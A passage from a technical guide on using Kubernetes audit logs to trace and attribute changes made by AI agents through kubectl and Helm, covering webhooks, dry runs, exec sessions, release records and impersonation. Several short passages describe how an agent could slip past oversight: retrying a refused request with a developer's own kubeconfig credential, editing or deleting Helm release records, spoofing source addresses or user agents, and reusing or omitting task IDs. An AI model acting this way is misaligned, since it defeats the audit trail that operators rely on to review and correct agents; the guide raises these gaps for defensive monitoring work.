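Most of these commands also read objects before or after the write. When a command covers several objects, kubectl sends a separate request for each. The API has no transactions to group these requests, so if an agent applies a file with ten objects and the seventh fails, the first six changes normally remain in place. The log has ten unrelated auditIDs, or fewer if the agent stopped the command early.

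Ordinary `kubectl apply`, also called client-side apply, compares the manifest with the object in the cluster and sends the differences. It also saves a copy of the manifest in an annotation, a free-form note in the object's metadata. `kubectl set image` doesn't update that annotation. If the pipeline deployed checkout with client-side apply, the response to the agent's patch would have version 1.5 in the spec and probably version 1.4 in the annotation. The annotation is only a clue to the earlier state, because someone may have changed the image between the pipeline's run and the agent's patch.

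`kubectl scale` writes to a subresource, so the response is a small Scale object rather than the Deployment. If the agent scaled checkout from three replicas to five, the Scale object would typically contain 5 in its spec and 3 in its status, because the status holds the controller's last count of Pods and no new ones exist yet. That count often matches the earlier replica setting, but it wouldn't if a previous rollout was still in progress.

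`kubectl drain` empties a machine before maintenance. It first marks the machine as closed to new Pods, then sends the server a request to evict each existing one. Each eviction is a `create` request, even though it deletes a Pod. A search for the verb `delete` would therefore miss the eviction and who requested it. It would normally find only a later request from the machine's kubelet, which removes each Pod once its containers have stopped. The server can refuse an eviction with status 429 if it would leave too few copies of an application running. kubectl then retries, so one Pod may have many failed evictions before one succeeds.

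### Changes made by admission webhooks

Some admission modules that change objects are built into the API server. Others are webhooks, services that an administrator sets up and the API server calls during a request. A webhook can return a JSON Patch, which the server applies before it stores the object.

Suppose the shop's cluster has a webhook that redirects all images to a local mirror. The agent asks for `registry.example/checkout:1.5`, and the server stores `mirror.example/checkout:1.5`. Without more information, an investigator might wonder whether the agent or the server made that substitution. The audit event has its own annotations, separate from those on the object, and two of them answer the question:

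```json
"annotations": {
  "mutation.webhook.admission.k8s.io/round_0_index_0":
    "{\"configuration\":\"image-mirror\",
      \"webhook\":\"mirror.shop.example\",\"mutated\":true}",
  "patch.webhook.admission.k8s.io/round_0_index_0":
    "{\"configuration\":\"image-mirror\",
      \"webhook\":\"mirror.shop.example\",
      \"patch\":[{\"op\":\"replace\",
        \"path\":\"/spec/template/spec/containers/0/image\",
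        \"value\":\"mirror.example/checkout:1.5\"}],
      \"patchType\":\"JSONPatch\"}"
}
```

The line breaks inside the strings are for readability. The first annotation records whether the webhook changed the object, and the server includes it at the Metadata level and above. The second contains the patch. According to Kubernetes' *package mutating*, the server logs it only at the Request level or higher, because it exposes part of the request body. Cai's *Admission Webhooks Configuration and Debugging Best Practices* gives the keys in full. They end with a round and an index. The index is the webhook's position in the sequence. The round increases if the server calls webhooks again because a later one changed the object.

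Built-in modules don't leave these two annotations. An investigator can find their changes by comparing the request with the response, but that comparison also includes the server's defaults, and nothing distinguishes them from the modules' changes.

A webhook may also act on a different object from the one the agent changed. Service meshes, which manage network traffic between applications, often use a webhook to add a container to every new Pod. The response to the agent's patch wouldn't contain that container, because the webhook acts when a controller creates the Pods. The webhook's patch would be in the audit events for the controller's requests to create them.

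Webhooks and controllers can also repeatedly undo each other's changes, for instance when a webhook adds a label and a controller removes it. Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices* recommends logging patches at the RequestResponse level and looking for repeated, identical changes to the same object. Such a pattern could explain why a setting doesn't stay fixed after an agent repairs it.

### Managed fields

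After the change to checkout, one entry in the Deployment's managed fields might look like this:

```json
{
  "manager": "kubectl-set",
  "operation": "Update",
  "apiVersion": "apps/v1",
  "time": "2026-12-01T10:15:04Z",
  "fieldsType": "FieldsV1",
  "fieldsV1": { "f:spec": { "f:template": { "f:spec": {
    "f:containers": { "k:{\"name\":\"checkout\"}": {
      "f:image": {}
    } }
  } } } }
}
```

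The entry means that a client calling itself `kubectl-set` last changed the image of the container `checkout`. The braces after `f:image` are empty because managed fields contain field names but not their values. The operation is `Apply` for server-side apply and `Update` for every other kind of write, according to Kubernetes' *Server-Side Apply*.

Managed fields are most helpful when the response contains a value that the request didn't. If checkout's memory limit looks wrong, the entry that lists the limit may belong to the pipeline, which would suggest that the agent's patch didn't change it. Managed fields are less helpful for tracing history. When the agent changed the image, the server removed `f:image` from the pipeline's entry, so the response no longer shows that the pipeline had set the image.

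The manager's name is weak evidence of identity because the client chooses it. An engineer and an agent who both run `kubectl set image` will appear as `kubectl-set`. Clients can also edit managed fields directly, though Kubernetes strongly discourages it. *KEP-5958*, a Kubernetes proposal, would let clients ask for responses without managed fields. The logged response might then lack them too, regardless of the audit policy.

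### Successful requests that change nothing

Agents often test a change with a dry run before making it. With `--dry-run=server`, kubectl sends a real request, and the server runs admission and validation but doesn't store the result. The response, including the status code, is almost the same as for a real change. For a patch, `dryRun=All` in the URL identifies the dry run. An investigator who overlooks it could conclude that an agent made a change it had only tested.

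Dry-run deletions are harder to spot because kubectl puts the dry-run option in the request body, not the URL. At the Metadata level, the event for a dry-run deletion looks like the event for a real one. A later event that reads or changes the same object, with the same UID, would show that it still exists. With `--dry-run=client`, kubectl doesn't send the write, so the log contains only any reads it made.

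A real request can also leave the object unchanged. If checkout already runs version 1.5, `kubectl set image` detects this after its first read and doesn't send a patch. `kubectl patch` and many other clients send one anyway. The server returns status 200 but skips the write because nothing is different, so the `resourceVersion` stays the same. Kubernetes' *package fieldmanager* includes a function that ignores the timestamps in managed fields, because a new timestamp alone could otherwise make an unchanged object look different.

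The request and response bodies alone don't show whether a patch changed anything. If a patch sets the image to 1.5 and the response contains 1.5, the image may have been 1.4 before the request, or it may already have been 1.5. To tell, an investigator needs the `resourceVersion` from an earlier copy of checkout. If it matches the one in the response, the request changed nothing.

### Rejected requests

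What the log records about a rejected request depends on which step rejected it. If fixer has no permission to patch Deployments, the server refuses the request before reading the body. The event has the status code 403 and the annotation `authorization.k8s.io/decision` with the value `forbid`, and a second annotation can give the reason. The event has no request body, even at the RequestResponse level, so the log shows that the agent tried to change checkout but not what the change was.

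If admission control or validation rejects the request, the server has already read the body, so the event includes it at the Request level and above. The response body is an error message. Built-in admission modules, such as the one that enforces resource quotas, use the code 403, as authorization failures do. An investigator can tell the two apart by checking the authorization annotation, which is `allow` if the agent had permission and a later step refused the request.

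A request can succeed even if its audit log entry has an annotation that reports a failure. Kubernetes' *Audit Annotations* lists `validation.policy.admission.k8s.io/validation_failure`, which reports that a request failed to meet an admission policy. Administrators can set a policy to record such failures without blocking the request.

### Commands inside a container

`kubectl exec` runs a command inside a running container. An agent might use it to read or edit an application's configuration file. The audit event for such a session has the resource `pods` and the subresource `exec`. The verb is `get` for recent versions of kubectl, which open the session with an HTTP GET, and `create` for older ones, which use a POST. A log that leaves out `get` requests, like the smaller of the two sets on AKS, can therefore miss sessions in which an agent changed files.

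The command is in the URL, so even the Metadata level includes it:

```
/api/v1/namespaces/shop/pods/checkout-7d9f-x2kqp/exec?command=sed&command=-i&command=s/timeout=5/timeout=30/&command=/etc/checkout.conf&container=checkout&stdout=true
```

Here the investigator can read the whole edit in the URL, along with any password typed as part of the command. If the agent had opened a shell instead, the URL would contain only `sh`, and the audit log would not contain anything the agent typed afterwards.

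Once an `exec` session starts, the connection switches from ordinary HTTP to a two-way stream, which the Kubernetes audit code records as status 101. This status shows that the session opened, but not whether the command worked, because the command's output and exit code travel through the stream and aren't in the audit log. The server treats `exec` as a long-running request and writes one event when the session starts and another when it ends, so the log shows how long the agent was connected.

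The edit to the configuration file doesn't change any Kubernetes object. The Deployment keeps the same spec and `resourceVersion`, and the edited file normally disappears when Kubernetes replaces the Pod. Checkout could behave differently for a few days and then return to normal, with the `exec` events as the only sign in the audit log. Szulik and colleagues decided at the outset that the log should cover a session's start, end and initial parameters but not its streamed traffic. To see what happened in an interactive shell, an investigator has to rely on the agent's transcript or on a tracer running on the Pod's machine.

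## How a Helm operation appears in the audit log

A Helm command specifies only a chart, the set of templates for an application's objects, so the agent running it may not know how many objects will change.

A chart also contains default values for the templates' settings. Installing a chart creates a release, a named installation in one namespace. Every install, upgrade or rollback of that release gets a new revision number, starting at 1.

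Suppose the pipeline installed the online shop with Helm as a release called "shop", now at revision 7. Instead of using `kubectl set image`, the agent upgrades the release:

```
helm upgrade shop ./shop-chart -n shop --reuse-values --set checkout.tag=1.5
```

The `--reuse-values` option keeps the settings from revision 7 except for the new image tag.

### The requests behind one upgrade

Helm runs on the agent's machine and uses the agent's credentials. The table shows the main requests for a small chart that contains the checkout Deployment, a ConfigMap and a hook. A hook is an object, often a Job, that Helm creates at a set point in an operation. This one backs up the database before each upgrade.

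| Verb | Object | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| `list` | Secrets labelled `owner=helm` | Find the latest revision |
| `create` | Secret `sh.helm.release.v1.shop.8` | Store revision 8 as "pending-upgrade" |
| `delete` | Job `shop-backup` | Remove the Job left by the last upgrade |
| `create` | Job `shop-backup` | Run the backup |
| `get`, then `patch` | Deployment `checkout` | Change the image |
| `get` | ConfigMap `shop-settings` | Check for differences and find none |
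| `update` | Secret `sh.helm.release.v1.shop.7` | Mark revision 7 as "superseded" |
| `update` | Secret `sh.helm.release.v1.shop.8` | Mark revision 8 as "deployed" |

Helm decides what to write by comparing the manifest of revision 7, the full text of the objects it sent last time, with the new manifest. According to the documentation on pkg.go.dev, it creates objects that don't exist yet, updates those that have changed and deletes those missing from the new manifest. A chart with 40 objects can therefore produce well over 40 requests.

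Helm has no option to give the requests from a single operation a shared auditID. If an operation fails partway through, the earlier changes stay in effect, as with a kubectl command that covers several objects.

The status "deployed" means that Helm finished its own work. Without the `--wait` option, Helm waits for hooks but not for the new Pods, so it can mark revision 8 "deployed" even if version 1.5 never starts.

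### How Helm 4 differs from Helm 3

Helm 4, released in November 2025, was the first major version in six years (InfoQ, 2025). Its most important change for the audit log is the use of server-side apply, in which the API server works out the differences. Helm 3 works out the differences itself by comparing the old manifest, the new manifest and the object in the cluster.

Helm 4 uses server-side apply by default for new releases, but upgrades and rollbacks use whatever method the release used before, according to Helm's overview of version 4. A release that began under Helm 3 therefore keeps using client-side apply until someone sets the `--server-side` flag. Matt Farina, a Helm maintainer, told The Stack that the project didn't want an upgrade to break something by switching methods.

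| | Client-side apply | Server-side apply |
|---|---|---|
| Object that needs no change | `get` only | `patch` anyway |
| New object | `create` | `patch` with status 201 |
| Body of a patch | The differences | The object's full manifest |
| Chart field that another client has changed | Helm usually overwrites it | Status 409, unless Helm forces the change |

Counting patches therefore overstates how much a server-side upgrade changed, and searching for `create` misses most of the objects the upgrade added. Helm's changelog lists a fix, dated 21 November 2025, for objects created during upgrades, so the earliest Helm 4 versions may have used `create` for these objects.

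*Utilize Server Side Apply for installs/upgrades* (Jenkins, 2023), the design proposal for this change, specifies that Helm saves the apply method with each revision. `helm get metadata` displays it. According to the proposal, upgrading a server-side release with an older version of Helm should return the release to client-side apply. An agent with an older version of Helm in its container could therefore cause that switch without being told to.

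### The release record

The Secrets in the table are Helm's own records of the release. Each one contains the chart, the values, the finished manifest, the hooks and a status for one revision. Code Engineered's *Helm Under The Hood* explains that Helm converts the record to JSON, compresses it with gzip and encodes it in base64, partly because etcd limits the size of objects. Kubernetes adds its own base64 encoding to every Secret, so reading a record by hand takes two decoding steps:

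```
kubectl get secret sh.helm.release.v1.shop.7 -n shop \
  -o jsonpath='{.data.release}' | base64 -d | base64 -d | gunzip
```

For the manifest alone, `helm get manifest shop --revision 7 -n shop` is simpler.

Helm's release record is the best way to group an upgrade's requests. The `create` event for the Secret `sh.helm.release.v1.shop.8` contains the release name, revision number, account and time. The last `update` to that Secret, when Helm sets the final status, marks the end of the operation. An investigator can list every write the account sent between those two times and compare the list with the manifest for revision 8. The comparison matters if the agent was also running kubectl commands or upgrading another release, because the list will include those writes too.

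Helm also marks objects with a label, `app.kubernetes.io/managed-by=Helm`, and two annotations that contain the release's name and namespace, all listed in Helm's *Troubleshooting*. These appear in the audit log when the policy records request or response bodies. They don't include the revision. They also stay on the object, so the response to a later `kubectl set image` would contain them too.

The audit policy shown earlier logs Secrets at Metadata, as GKE and EKS do. At that level the log keeps the name of the release Secret but not the values the agent set, the chart version or the manifest. It doesn't show whether the last update changed the status to "deployed" or "failed". A rollback, like an upgrade, creates a Secret with the next revision number, so the two can look the same in the log.

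An exception for these Secrets is hard to write into the policy, because each revision's Secret has a new name and a rule can match exact object names but not a prefix. An exception could also expose credentials, which charts and values files may include, according to Helm's guide to advanced techniques.

In practice, the investigator has to read the record from the cluster while it still exists. The agent, `fixer`, could edit or delete the records there, because running Helm requires permission to read and write Secrets in the shop's namespace. Even at the Metadata level, the log would show such a change as an `update` or `delete` outside any Helm operation.

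Helm can store its records elsewhere, depending on the `HELM_DRIVER` environment variable. If Helm uses ConfigMaps, an audit policy that logs ConfigMaps in full also copies the records into the log. If Helm uses an SQL database, which it recommends for records over 1 MB, the audit log does not include them. An agent whose `HELM_DRIVER` setting differs from the pipeline's would not find the existing release.

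### 1,300 log lines from one chart

Real charts produce far more log entries than the example. Franzil and colleagues found that installing a chart for Prometheus, a monitoring system, generated at least 1,300 lines of audit log. Falco, a security tool that checks each line against a set of rules, produced 389 lines of output from them.

Most of the errors and warnings concerned new components using Secrets. In the paper's example, a service account that the chart had set up reads a configuration Secret, which it has permission to do. None of the activity was malicious, assuming the install was legitimate. Falco couldn't take the install into account because it examines each log line separately.

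The figure of 1,300 for the chart depends on the audit policy and the size of the cluster, and it includes requests from programs other than Helm. The release record helps identify the requests Helm sent, but it doesn't list what controllers and newly installed programs did afterwards.

An agent that installs a monitoring chart during a repair could therefore trigger hundreds of warnings. A reviewer who starts from the release Secret can check one install instead of 389 separate lines, but would still need to check separately for any harmful request hidden among them.

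### Upgrades that stop halfway

If an API request fails during an upgrade, Helm normally marks the new revision as "failed" and leaves the objects as they are, so some may have the new configuration and others the old one. The `--rollback-on-failure` option, called `--atomic` in Helm 3, makes Helm attempt a rollback. The rollback requires more API requests, so it can fail too. GitLab's *Helm Upgrade is Stuck* describes deployments that time out after 90 minutes and start a rollback, which can also time out.

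Helm 3 can also report success when part of an upgrade has failed. The Helm 4 changelog lists a fix that makes Helm return an error when it can't delete an object during an upgrade. Helm 3 could mark the release "deployed" even though the object was still in the cluster. The audit log would contain the failed `delete` request and its error code.

If the Helm process dies, it may not record a failure. Wikimedia's engineers found releases stuck at "pending-upgrade" after someone pressed Ctrl+C or lost a connection. In a SUSE forum thread, *Helm upgrade failed another operation is in progress*, a user describes a Rancher upgrade in March 2024 that seemed to succeed. The user discovered that revision 2 was still pending only when trying the next upgrade. Agents are likely to run into this problem because their tools often stop commands that take too long.

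A pending revision blocks further upgrades. According to a Helm commit message, Helm added this safeguard because two upgrades could otherwise change the same objects at once. If two upgrades start at exactly the same time, both try to create the same release Secret, and one fails because the Secret already exists. The failed attempt appears in the audit log with status code 409.

An agent might respond to the "another operation is in progress" error by deleting the pending Secret. That clears the error, but it also deletes the manifest and values of the interrupted upgrade, which the log doesn't keep. Saving the Secret first would let an engineer compare its manifest with the write requests in the log and work out which objects Helm had reached.

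### What `helm rollback` restores

`helm rollback shop 7` sends the objects from revision 7's manifest to the API server again and stores the result as revision 9. Without a revision number, the command rolls back to the previous revision, which may be a failed one if the agent made several attempts. Since June 2026, `helm history` has had a column that shows which revision a rollback returned to.

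The manifest contains what Helm sent, which may differ from what was in the cluster just before the agent's upgrade. Suppose the chart specifies three replicas of checkout, but an engineer had scaled it to five with `kubectl scale`. With client-side apply, the agent's upgrade changes the image and also resets the number of replicas to three. Rolling back to revision 7 restores version 1.4 of the image but leaves three replicas, because the release record never contained the number five. With server-side apply, the upgrade would stop with a conflict unless the agent added `--force-conflicts`.

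Settings that aren't in the chart, such as an environment variable the agent added with `kubectl edit`, usually survive both the upgrade and the rollback. Custom resources are less predictable under client-side apply, because Helm doesn't merge them with the version in the cluster. If the agent edits a field in a custom resource directly and both revisions have the same value for that field, the rollback can leave the agent's edit in place.

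Under server-side apply, a conflict can also stop a rollback if another client has taken control of a field that the rollback needs to change. This is one reason Jenkins calls rollbacks "best effort".

Custom resource definitions (CRDs) register new resource types with the API server. According to Helm's *Custom Resource Definitions*, Helm installs any missing CRDs from a chart's `crds` directory but doesn't upgrade or delete existing ones. An agent upgrading such a chart may have to apply new CRDs with kubectl. A later rollback restores the application's older objects but leaves the new CRDs in place, and the two may be incompatible.

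A Helm rollback doesn't reverse the effects of hooks. If a hook Job changed a database's structure before an upgrade, the change remains after the rollback, and the earlier version of the application may no longer work with the database. Helm's *Chart Hooks* describes hooks that run before and after a rollback, so a chart's developer can include a Job that reverses the change, but Helm doesn't create one automatically. The agent can skip hooks with `--no-hooks`. Helm doesn't track the objects that hooks create as part of the release, and by default it leaves a finished Job in place until the hook runs again.

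The release record does not include the application's stored data. If an upgrade deletes a storage volume and its contents, a rollback can create a new volume but cannot recover the data.

A first install has no earlier revision to roll back to, so undoing it means running `helm uninstall`, which can delete more than the install created. By default, Helm refuses to install over an object that belongs to something else, but `--take-ownership` makes it adopt the object. If the agent used that option to get past the error, a later uninstall would also delete the adopted object.

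### When Helm has deleted the old revision

By default, Helm keeps ten revisions of each release. If the agent changes the shop's settings through ten successful upgrades, the tenth removes revision 7, the last one from before the agent started. `helm rollback` can then return only to a revision that the agent made. Uninstalling a release removes its whole history unless the command includes `--keep-history`.

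The audit log records that Helm deleted `sh.helm.release.v1.shop.7`, but not what was in it. A team can use `--history-max` to raise the number of revisions Helm keeps for each release, or have the agent save the output of `helm get all` outside the cluster before its first upgrade.

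## Attribution: whose request it was

The username in the event for the change to checkout is `system:serviceaccount:agents:fixer`. It identifies the account whose credential came with the request, but not necessarily the agent, because several agents can use one account and an agent can use a person's account. An investigator may want to answer five separate questions, and the log is much more useful for some than for others.

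| Question | Where to look in the event | When the log has no answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which credential did the sender use? | `user`, including the credential ID in `user.extra` | Rarely, though some credentials have no ID |
| Which workload held the credential? | Pod and node names in `user.extra`, last address in `sourceIPs` | The token has no link to a Pod |
| Which agent session acted? | No dedicated field | The team hasn't given each session its own token, Pod or task ID |
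| On whose behalf? | `impersonatedUser` | The client didn't use impersonation |
| Why? | No field | Always |

The server records all of these fields at the Metadata level and above, so a team that doesn't log request bodies can still have good attribution.

The `authorization.k8s.io/reason` annotation records only why the server allowed the request, for example by naming the role binding that gave fixer its permission, so it does not answer the last question.

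### The authenticated user

If fixer runs in a Pod, the identity fields might look like this, with illustrative values:

```json
"user": {
  "username": "system:serviceaccount:agents:fixer",
  "uid": "b1d7c3f0-52aa-4c0e-8f19-6a3e0d94c7b2",
  "groups": [
    "system:serviceaccounts",
    "system:serviceaccounts:agents",
    "system:authenticated"
  ],
  "extra": {
    "authentication.kubernetes.io/credential-id":
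      ["JTI=e4a90c1d-7b36-4f58-9d02-31c8f5ab6e70"],
    "authentication.kubernetes.io/pod-name": ["fixer-t481-x7k2p"],
    "authentication.kubernetes.io/pod-uid":
      ["0f6be2a4-1c9d-4e73-b5a8-d27740e1936c"],
    "authentication.kubernetes.io/node-name": ["worker-2"]
  }
},
"sourceIPs": ["10.0.4.17"],
"userAgent": "kubectl/v1.37.0 (linux/amd64) kubernetes/3c1f9ab"
```

The server derives everything under `user` from the token, after checking its signature, so the client can't alter it. The `uid` belongs to the service account. If someone deletes the fixer account and creates another with the same name, the new account has the same username but a different `uid`.

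The credential ID identifies one particular token. For a client certificate, the equivalent is `X509SHA256` followed by the certificate's fingerprint, as shown in an example event in Kubernetes' *KEP-5284* (2025), a design proposal about impersonation. Nobody can log in with either value, so both are safe to log.

The Pod and node names come from a bound token, which Kubernetes issues to a particular Pod and which stops working after the Pod is gone. Kubernetes normally replaces a Pod's token about once an hour, so an agent session that lasts an afternoon will have several credential IDs but only one Pod UID.

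A service account token issued by `kubectl create token` isn't tied to a Pod unless the user asks for it to be. Elastic's *How to correlate Kubernetes audit logs with container runtime data* describes a simulated attack on an EKS cluster in which a compromised service account read Secrets, requested a new token and created a privileged Pod. The audit events included the service account's name but no Pod name. The investigators had to work from the Pods that the account had created or opened sessions in, and those Pods don't show where the requests came from.

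When an event includes a Pod name, the server has read that name from the token. Elastic treats it as direct evidence of which Pod made the call, but a stolen token would carry the same name. If an attacker copied fixer's token to another machine, the events would still contain `fixer-t481-x7k2p` until the token expired or Kubernetes deleted the Pod. An investigator who suspects this can compare the Pod's IP address with the last address in `sourceIPs`.

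### User agents and source addresses

The `userAgent` field holds an HTTP header in which client software gives its name and version. The "agent" in the field's name does not refer to an AI agent. The Kubernetes field reference warns readers not to trust the field, because the server copies whatever the client sends. In the older server code that Apache hosts, the server only cuts the text at 1,024 characters.

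The user agent header is still useful as a lead. In its simulated attack, Elastic found the compromised account by searching for service accounts whose requests came from `curl` or `python-requests`, since most software in a cluster uses other clients. But `curl` can send kubectl's user agent with one extra option, so an ordinary value doesn't rule out an attacker. An AI agent that runs kubectl also has the same user agent as a person who runs the same version.

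Source addresses are partly reliable. The server first lists any addresses from the `X-Forwarded-For` and `X-Real-Ip` headers, which proxies use to pass on a client's address. It then adds the address at the other end of the connection, unless that address is already last in the list. Suppose a client at 10.0.4.17 adds a header that claims the request came from 10.0.9.9. The event would contain:

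```json
"sourceIPs": ["10.0.9.9", "10.0.4.17"]
```

Someone who reads only the first address would look at the wrong machine. The client can set every address except the last to any value.

The last address in `sourceIPs` may not be the agent's either. If the agent works through a tool server, the address is the tool server's, and if a load balancer or gateway stands in front of the API server, it may be that machine's. The earlier addresses are then only as reliable as the proxy that supplied them. They are usable if the proxy replaces the client's `X-Forwarded-For` header, but if it only adds to the header, any false entries remain.

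### An agent with a developer's kubeconfig

Suppose Jane, an engineer, starts a coding agent on her laptop. The agent runs kubectl, which reads the cluster's address and her credentials from her kubeconfig file. The API server authenticates the agent's patch as `jane@shop.example`. The certificate fingerprint, source address and user agent are the same as when Jane types a command herself.

No field in the audit event shows whether the person or their agent made the request. A long run of requests at machine speed might suggest an agent, but a shell script produces the same pattern. The evidence has to come from the laptop where kubectl ran, either from the agent's transcript or from process records that show which program started kubectl.

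The remedy is to give the agent a different credential before it starts. Jane can request a token for fixer that lasts an hour:

```
kubectl create token fixer -n agents --duration=1h
```

This also leaves a link from Jane to the session. The token request is itself an API request, so it has an audit event with Jane as the user, and the server adds an annotation with the new token's ID:

```json
"annotations": {
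  "authentication.kubernetes.io/issued-credential-id":
    "JTI=5d20f7c8-93be-4a16-8e4f-c07a1b6d29e3"
}
```

Every request the agent then sends with that token has the same value in its `credential-id` field. If Jane requests a new token for each session, the credential ID works as a session ID, and the annotation shows who started the session. The policy shown earlier logs token requests at the Metadata level, which is enough for this.

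The arrangement works only if the agent can't read Jane's own kubeconfig. If the server refuses one of fixer's requests, an agent that can read Jane's home directory may find her credential and retry with it.

Some cloud providers add their own identity fields. On EKS, `user.extra` can include the name of the AWS session, which a program chooses when it requests temporary credentials for a role. An agent launcher could put the agent's session ID in that name.

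### Several agents under one service account

The agents in the Kubo case shared a service account or token, so the team couldn't tell their tasks apart. Kubo cites the deployment company Qovery as saying that nobody can add identity to audit events after the server has written them.

Audit events can often still distinguish agents that share an account but not a token. If two agents run in separate Pods under the account fixer, and each uses the bound token that Kubernetes gave its Pod, their events contain different Pod names and UIDs. If someone copies one long-lived token into both agents' settings, the credential ID is the same too, and only the source address might differ. A team in Kubo's position should therefore check `user.extra` before giving up on old events.

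Tasks that run one after another in a single Pod are harder to separate, because only the time of a request shows which task made it. Running each agent in its own Job, as InfoQ describes, avoids this. Kubernetes bases the name of a Job's Pod on the name of the Job, so a launcher that calls the Job `fixer-t481` gets Pod names like the one in the example event. Every event then includes the task number, even after Kubernetes deletes the Pod.

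Separate Pods make attribution possible, but agents with different jobs also need separate service accounts to limit what each agent can do. One account for each kind of agent and one Pod for each task is probably enough for most teams, and it avoids creating a new set of permissions for every run.

### How impersonation works

A tool server that acts for many people has a different problem. It authenticates with its own account, so an event identifies the tool server but not the person who asked for the change. Kubernetes' answer is impersonation, in which a client authenticates as itself and asks the server to treat the request as someone else's. Kubernetes' *User Impersonation* describes the process, which works like this for a tool server with the service account `tools`:

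1. The tool server sends its own token and a header, `Impersonate-User: jane@shop.example`.
2. The API server authenticates the sender as `tools`.
3. It checks whether `tools` has permission to impersonate Jane.
4. It replaces the request's identity with Jane's.
5. It checks whether Jane has permission to patch Deployments in the shop's namespace.

The audit log keeps the original caller's identity when a request uses impersonation. The audit code runs between steps 2 and 3, so it captures the first identity before the server switches to the second. The event records `tools` in `user` and Jane in a separate field, `impersonatedUser`. Any Pod name from the tool server's token also stays in the event.

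The claim is closer to the truth elsewhere in Kubernetes. Authorisation and admission modules receive only Jane's identity, so a webhook that labels each object with the last person to change it would write her name. KEP-5284 explicitly excludes giving authorisation webhooks both names. Error messages can mislead in the same way. In the proposal's example event, the server refuses a request from an administrator impersonating a user called `panda`. The error message names `panda` as the user who can't list Pods, and the administrator's name appears only in the `user` field.

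A search for Jane's activity therefore has to check `user.username` for her own commands and `impersonatedUser` for what the tool server did as her. The `users` lists in the audit policy match only the authenticated name, so a rule meant to cover the tool server's request has to list `tools`, not `jane@shop.example`.

Impersonating Jane doesn't automatically include her groups. The client has to send them in `Impersonate-Group` headers, and it needs permission to impersonate each one. If Jane's access comes from a group called `developers` and the tool server sends only her name, the API server will reject the patch. Service accounts are an exception, since the API server adds their standard groups.

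The API server also cannot check that Jane asked for anything, only that `tools` is allowed to impersonate her. The `impersonatedUser` field is therefore only as reliable as the tool server's own login and authorisation. If an agent got the tool server to send a different name, the log would attribute the request to the wrong user.

Some tool servers pass on each user's own token instead of using impersonation. The API server can then verify Jane directly, but the event has only her identity in `user`, so her agent's requests again look like her own. The tool server appears at most as a source address or user agent. Impersonation is better for telling agents and people apart because the event records both the tool server's identity and Jane's.

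### Constrained impersonation

Under the original permission, a verb called `impersonate`, a client that may impersonate Jane can do everything Jane can do, in every namespace. If an administrator grants the permission for all users and groups, the client can also impersonate `system:masters`, the group with unrestricted access to the cluster.

Qiu (2025), in *acting-as rather than impersonate*, raised this problem with the Kubernetes developers responsible for authentication. Qiu's project managed virtual machines on several clusters from one central system. A program on each cluster received users' requests and passed them to the API server by impersonating the users, as a tool server does for an agent's users. Because the program could impersonate anyone, Qiu saw both security and audit problems. Qiu suggested that a program acting as Alice should have only the permissions that both it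 and Alice have.

The design that Kubernetes adopted, constrained impersonation, works somewhat differently. The client needs two permissions, one to use an identity and another to perform a certain action while using it. It doesn't need permission to perform the action under its own name. These roles would let the tool server read and patch the shop's Deployments as Jane:

```yaml
apiVersion: rbac.authorization.k8s.io/v1
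kind: ClusterRole
metadata:
  name: tools-identity
rules:
  - apiGroups: ["authentication.k8s.io"]
    resources: ["users"]
    resourceNames: ["jane@shop.example"]
    verbs: ["impersonate:user-info"]
---
apiVersion: rbac.authorization.k8s.io/v1
kind: Role
metadata:
  name: tools-actions
  namespace: shop
rules:
  - apiGroups: ["apps"]
    resources: ["deployments"]
    verbs:
      - "impersonate-on:user-info:get"
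      - "impersonate-on:user-info:patch"
```

An administrator also has to bind both roles to `tools`. Jane still needs her own permission to patch Deployments, as with ordinary impersonation. It makes sense to give `tools` no direct permission to change anything, because every successful write it makes must then include the name of an impersonated user.

When the server allows a request under these rules, the event has an additional field:

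```json
"user": { "username": "system:serviceaccount:agents:tools" },
"impersonatedUser": {
  "username": "jane@shop.example",
  "groups": ["system:authenticated"]
},
"authenticationMetadata": {
  "impersonationConstraint": "impersonate:user-info"
}
```

The value of `impersonationConstraint` is the verb that allowed the use of Jane's identity. Service accounts and nodes (the cluster's machines) have their own verbs. The field doesn't include the action, which is already in the event's `verb`.

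An event with an `impersonatedUser` but no `impersonationConstraint` shows that the client got through on the old `impersonate` permission. The API server checks the new permissions first and falls back to the old one if they don't allow the request, so an administrator who adds the new roles but forgets to remove the old one hasn't restricted the tool server. The API server also counts impersonation attempts in a metric, `apiserver_impersonation_attempts_total`, where these requests have the mode `legacy`.

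Constrained impersonation can't allow an account different actions for each person it impersonates. Suppose `tools` should patch Deployments as Jane but only read them as Omar. The API server checks the identity and the action separately, so `tools` could also patch Deployments as Omar if Omar has that permission. A team that needs strict separation can run two tool servers with separate accounts.

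The feature was introduced as an alpha in Kubernetes 1.35 and has been in beta, and on by default, since 1.36. KEP-5284 planned a stable version for 1.38, but that looks very unlikely. Bisi (2026), in *Kubernetes Security*, reported on 4 December that the feature was still in beta and that its tracking issue was labelled "rotten", meaning it had been inactive for a long time. According to Last Week in Kubernetes Development's *Week Ending November 29, 2026* (2026), the developers were by then considering only release-blocking changes for 1.38. Teams can use the feature today, though details may still change.

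### Putting a task ID in every event

Impersonation can also carry extra fields, which are free-form labels attached to the impersonated identity. Since version 1.35, kubectl has had a flag for them:

```
kubectl set image deployment/checkout checkout=registry.example/checkout:1.5 \
  -n shop --as=jane@shop.example --as-user-extra=task-id=T-481
```

kubectl sends the label in a header called `Impersonate-Extra-task-id`, and the server copies it into the event:

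```json
"impersonatedUser": {
  "username": "jane@shop.example",
  "groups": ["system:authenticated"],
  "extra": { "task-id": ["T-481"] }
}
```

An investigator can now find every request in the task with one search, then look up T-481 in the agent's transcripts to see the reason for the task. The client needs permission for each label it uses, so the `tools-identity` role above needs another rule with the resource `userextras/task-id` and the verb `impersonate:user-info`.

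A launcher can write the same settings into the kubeconfig it gives the agent, so the agent doesn't have to remember the flags. Helm reads that file too, so all the requests Helm itself sends during an upgrade would have the same task ID, which would link them even though they don't share an auditID.

According to KEP-5284, the constrained permission for impersonating a service account applies only if the request has no other impersonation headers. A request that adds a task ID to fixer's identity has another such header, so it needs the old `impersonate` permission. An administrator can let fixer impersonate itself by granting that permission for only the fixer account and the `task-id` label. The agent already is fixer, so it gains no new power over the cluster.

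The label is good evidence if a tool server adds the task ID outside the agent's control. An agent that types the ID itself, or can edit the kubeconfig, could reuse an old ID or leave it out. Permission rules can prevent at least the reuse, because they can list the values a client may send. A launcher could create a rule for T-481 when the task starts and delete it when the task ends, although that adds work and generates more audit events.

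### Matching a tool call to its audit event

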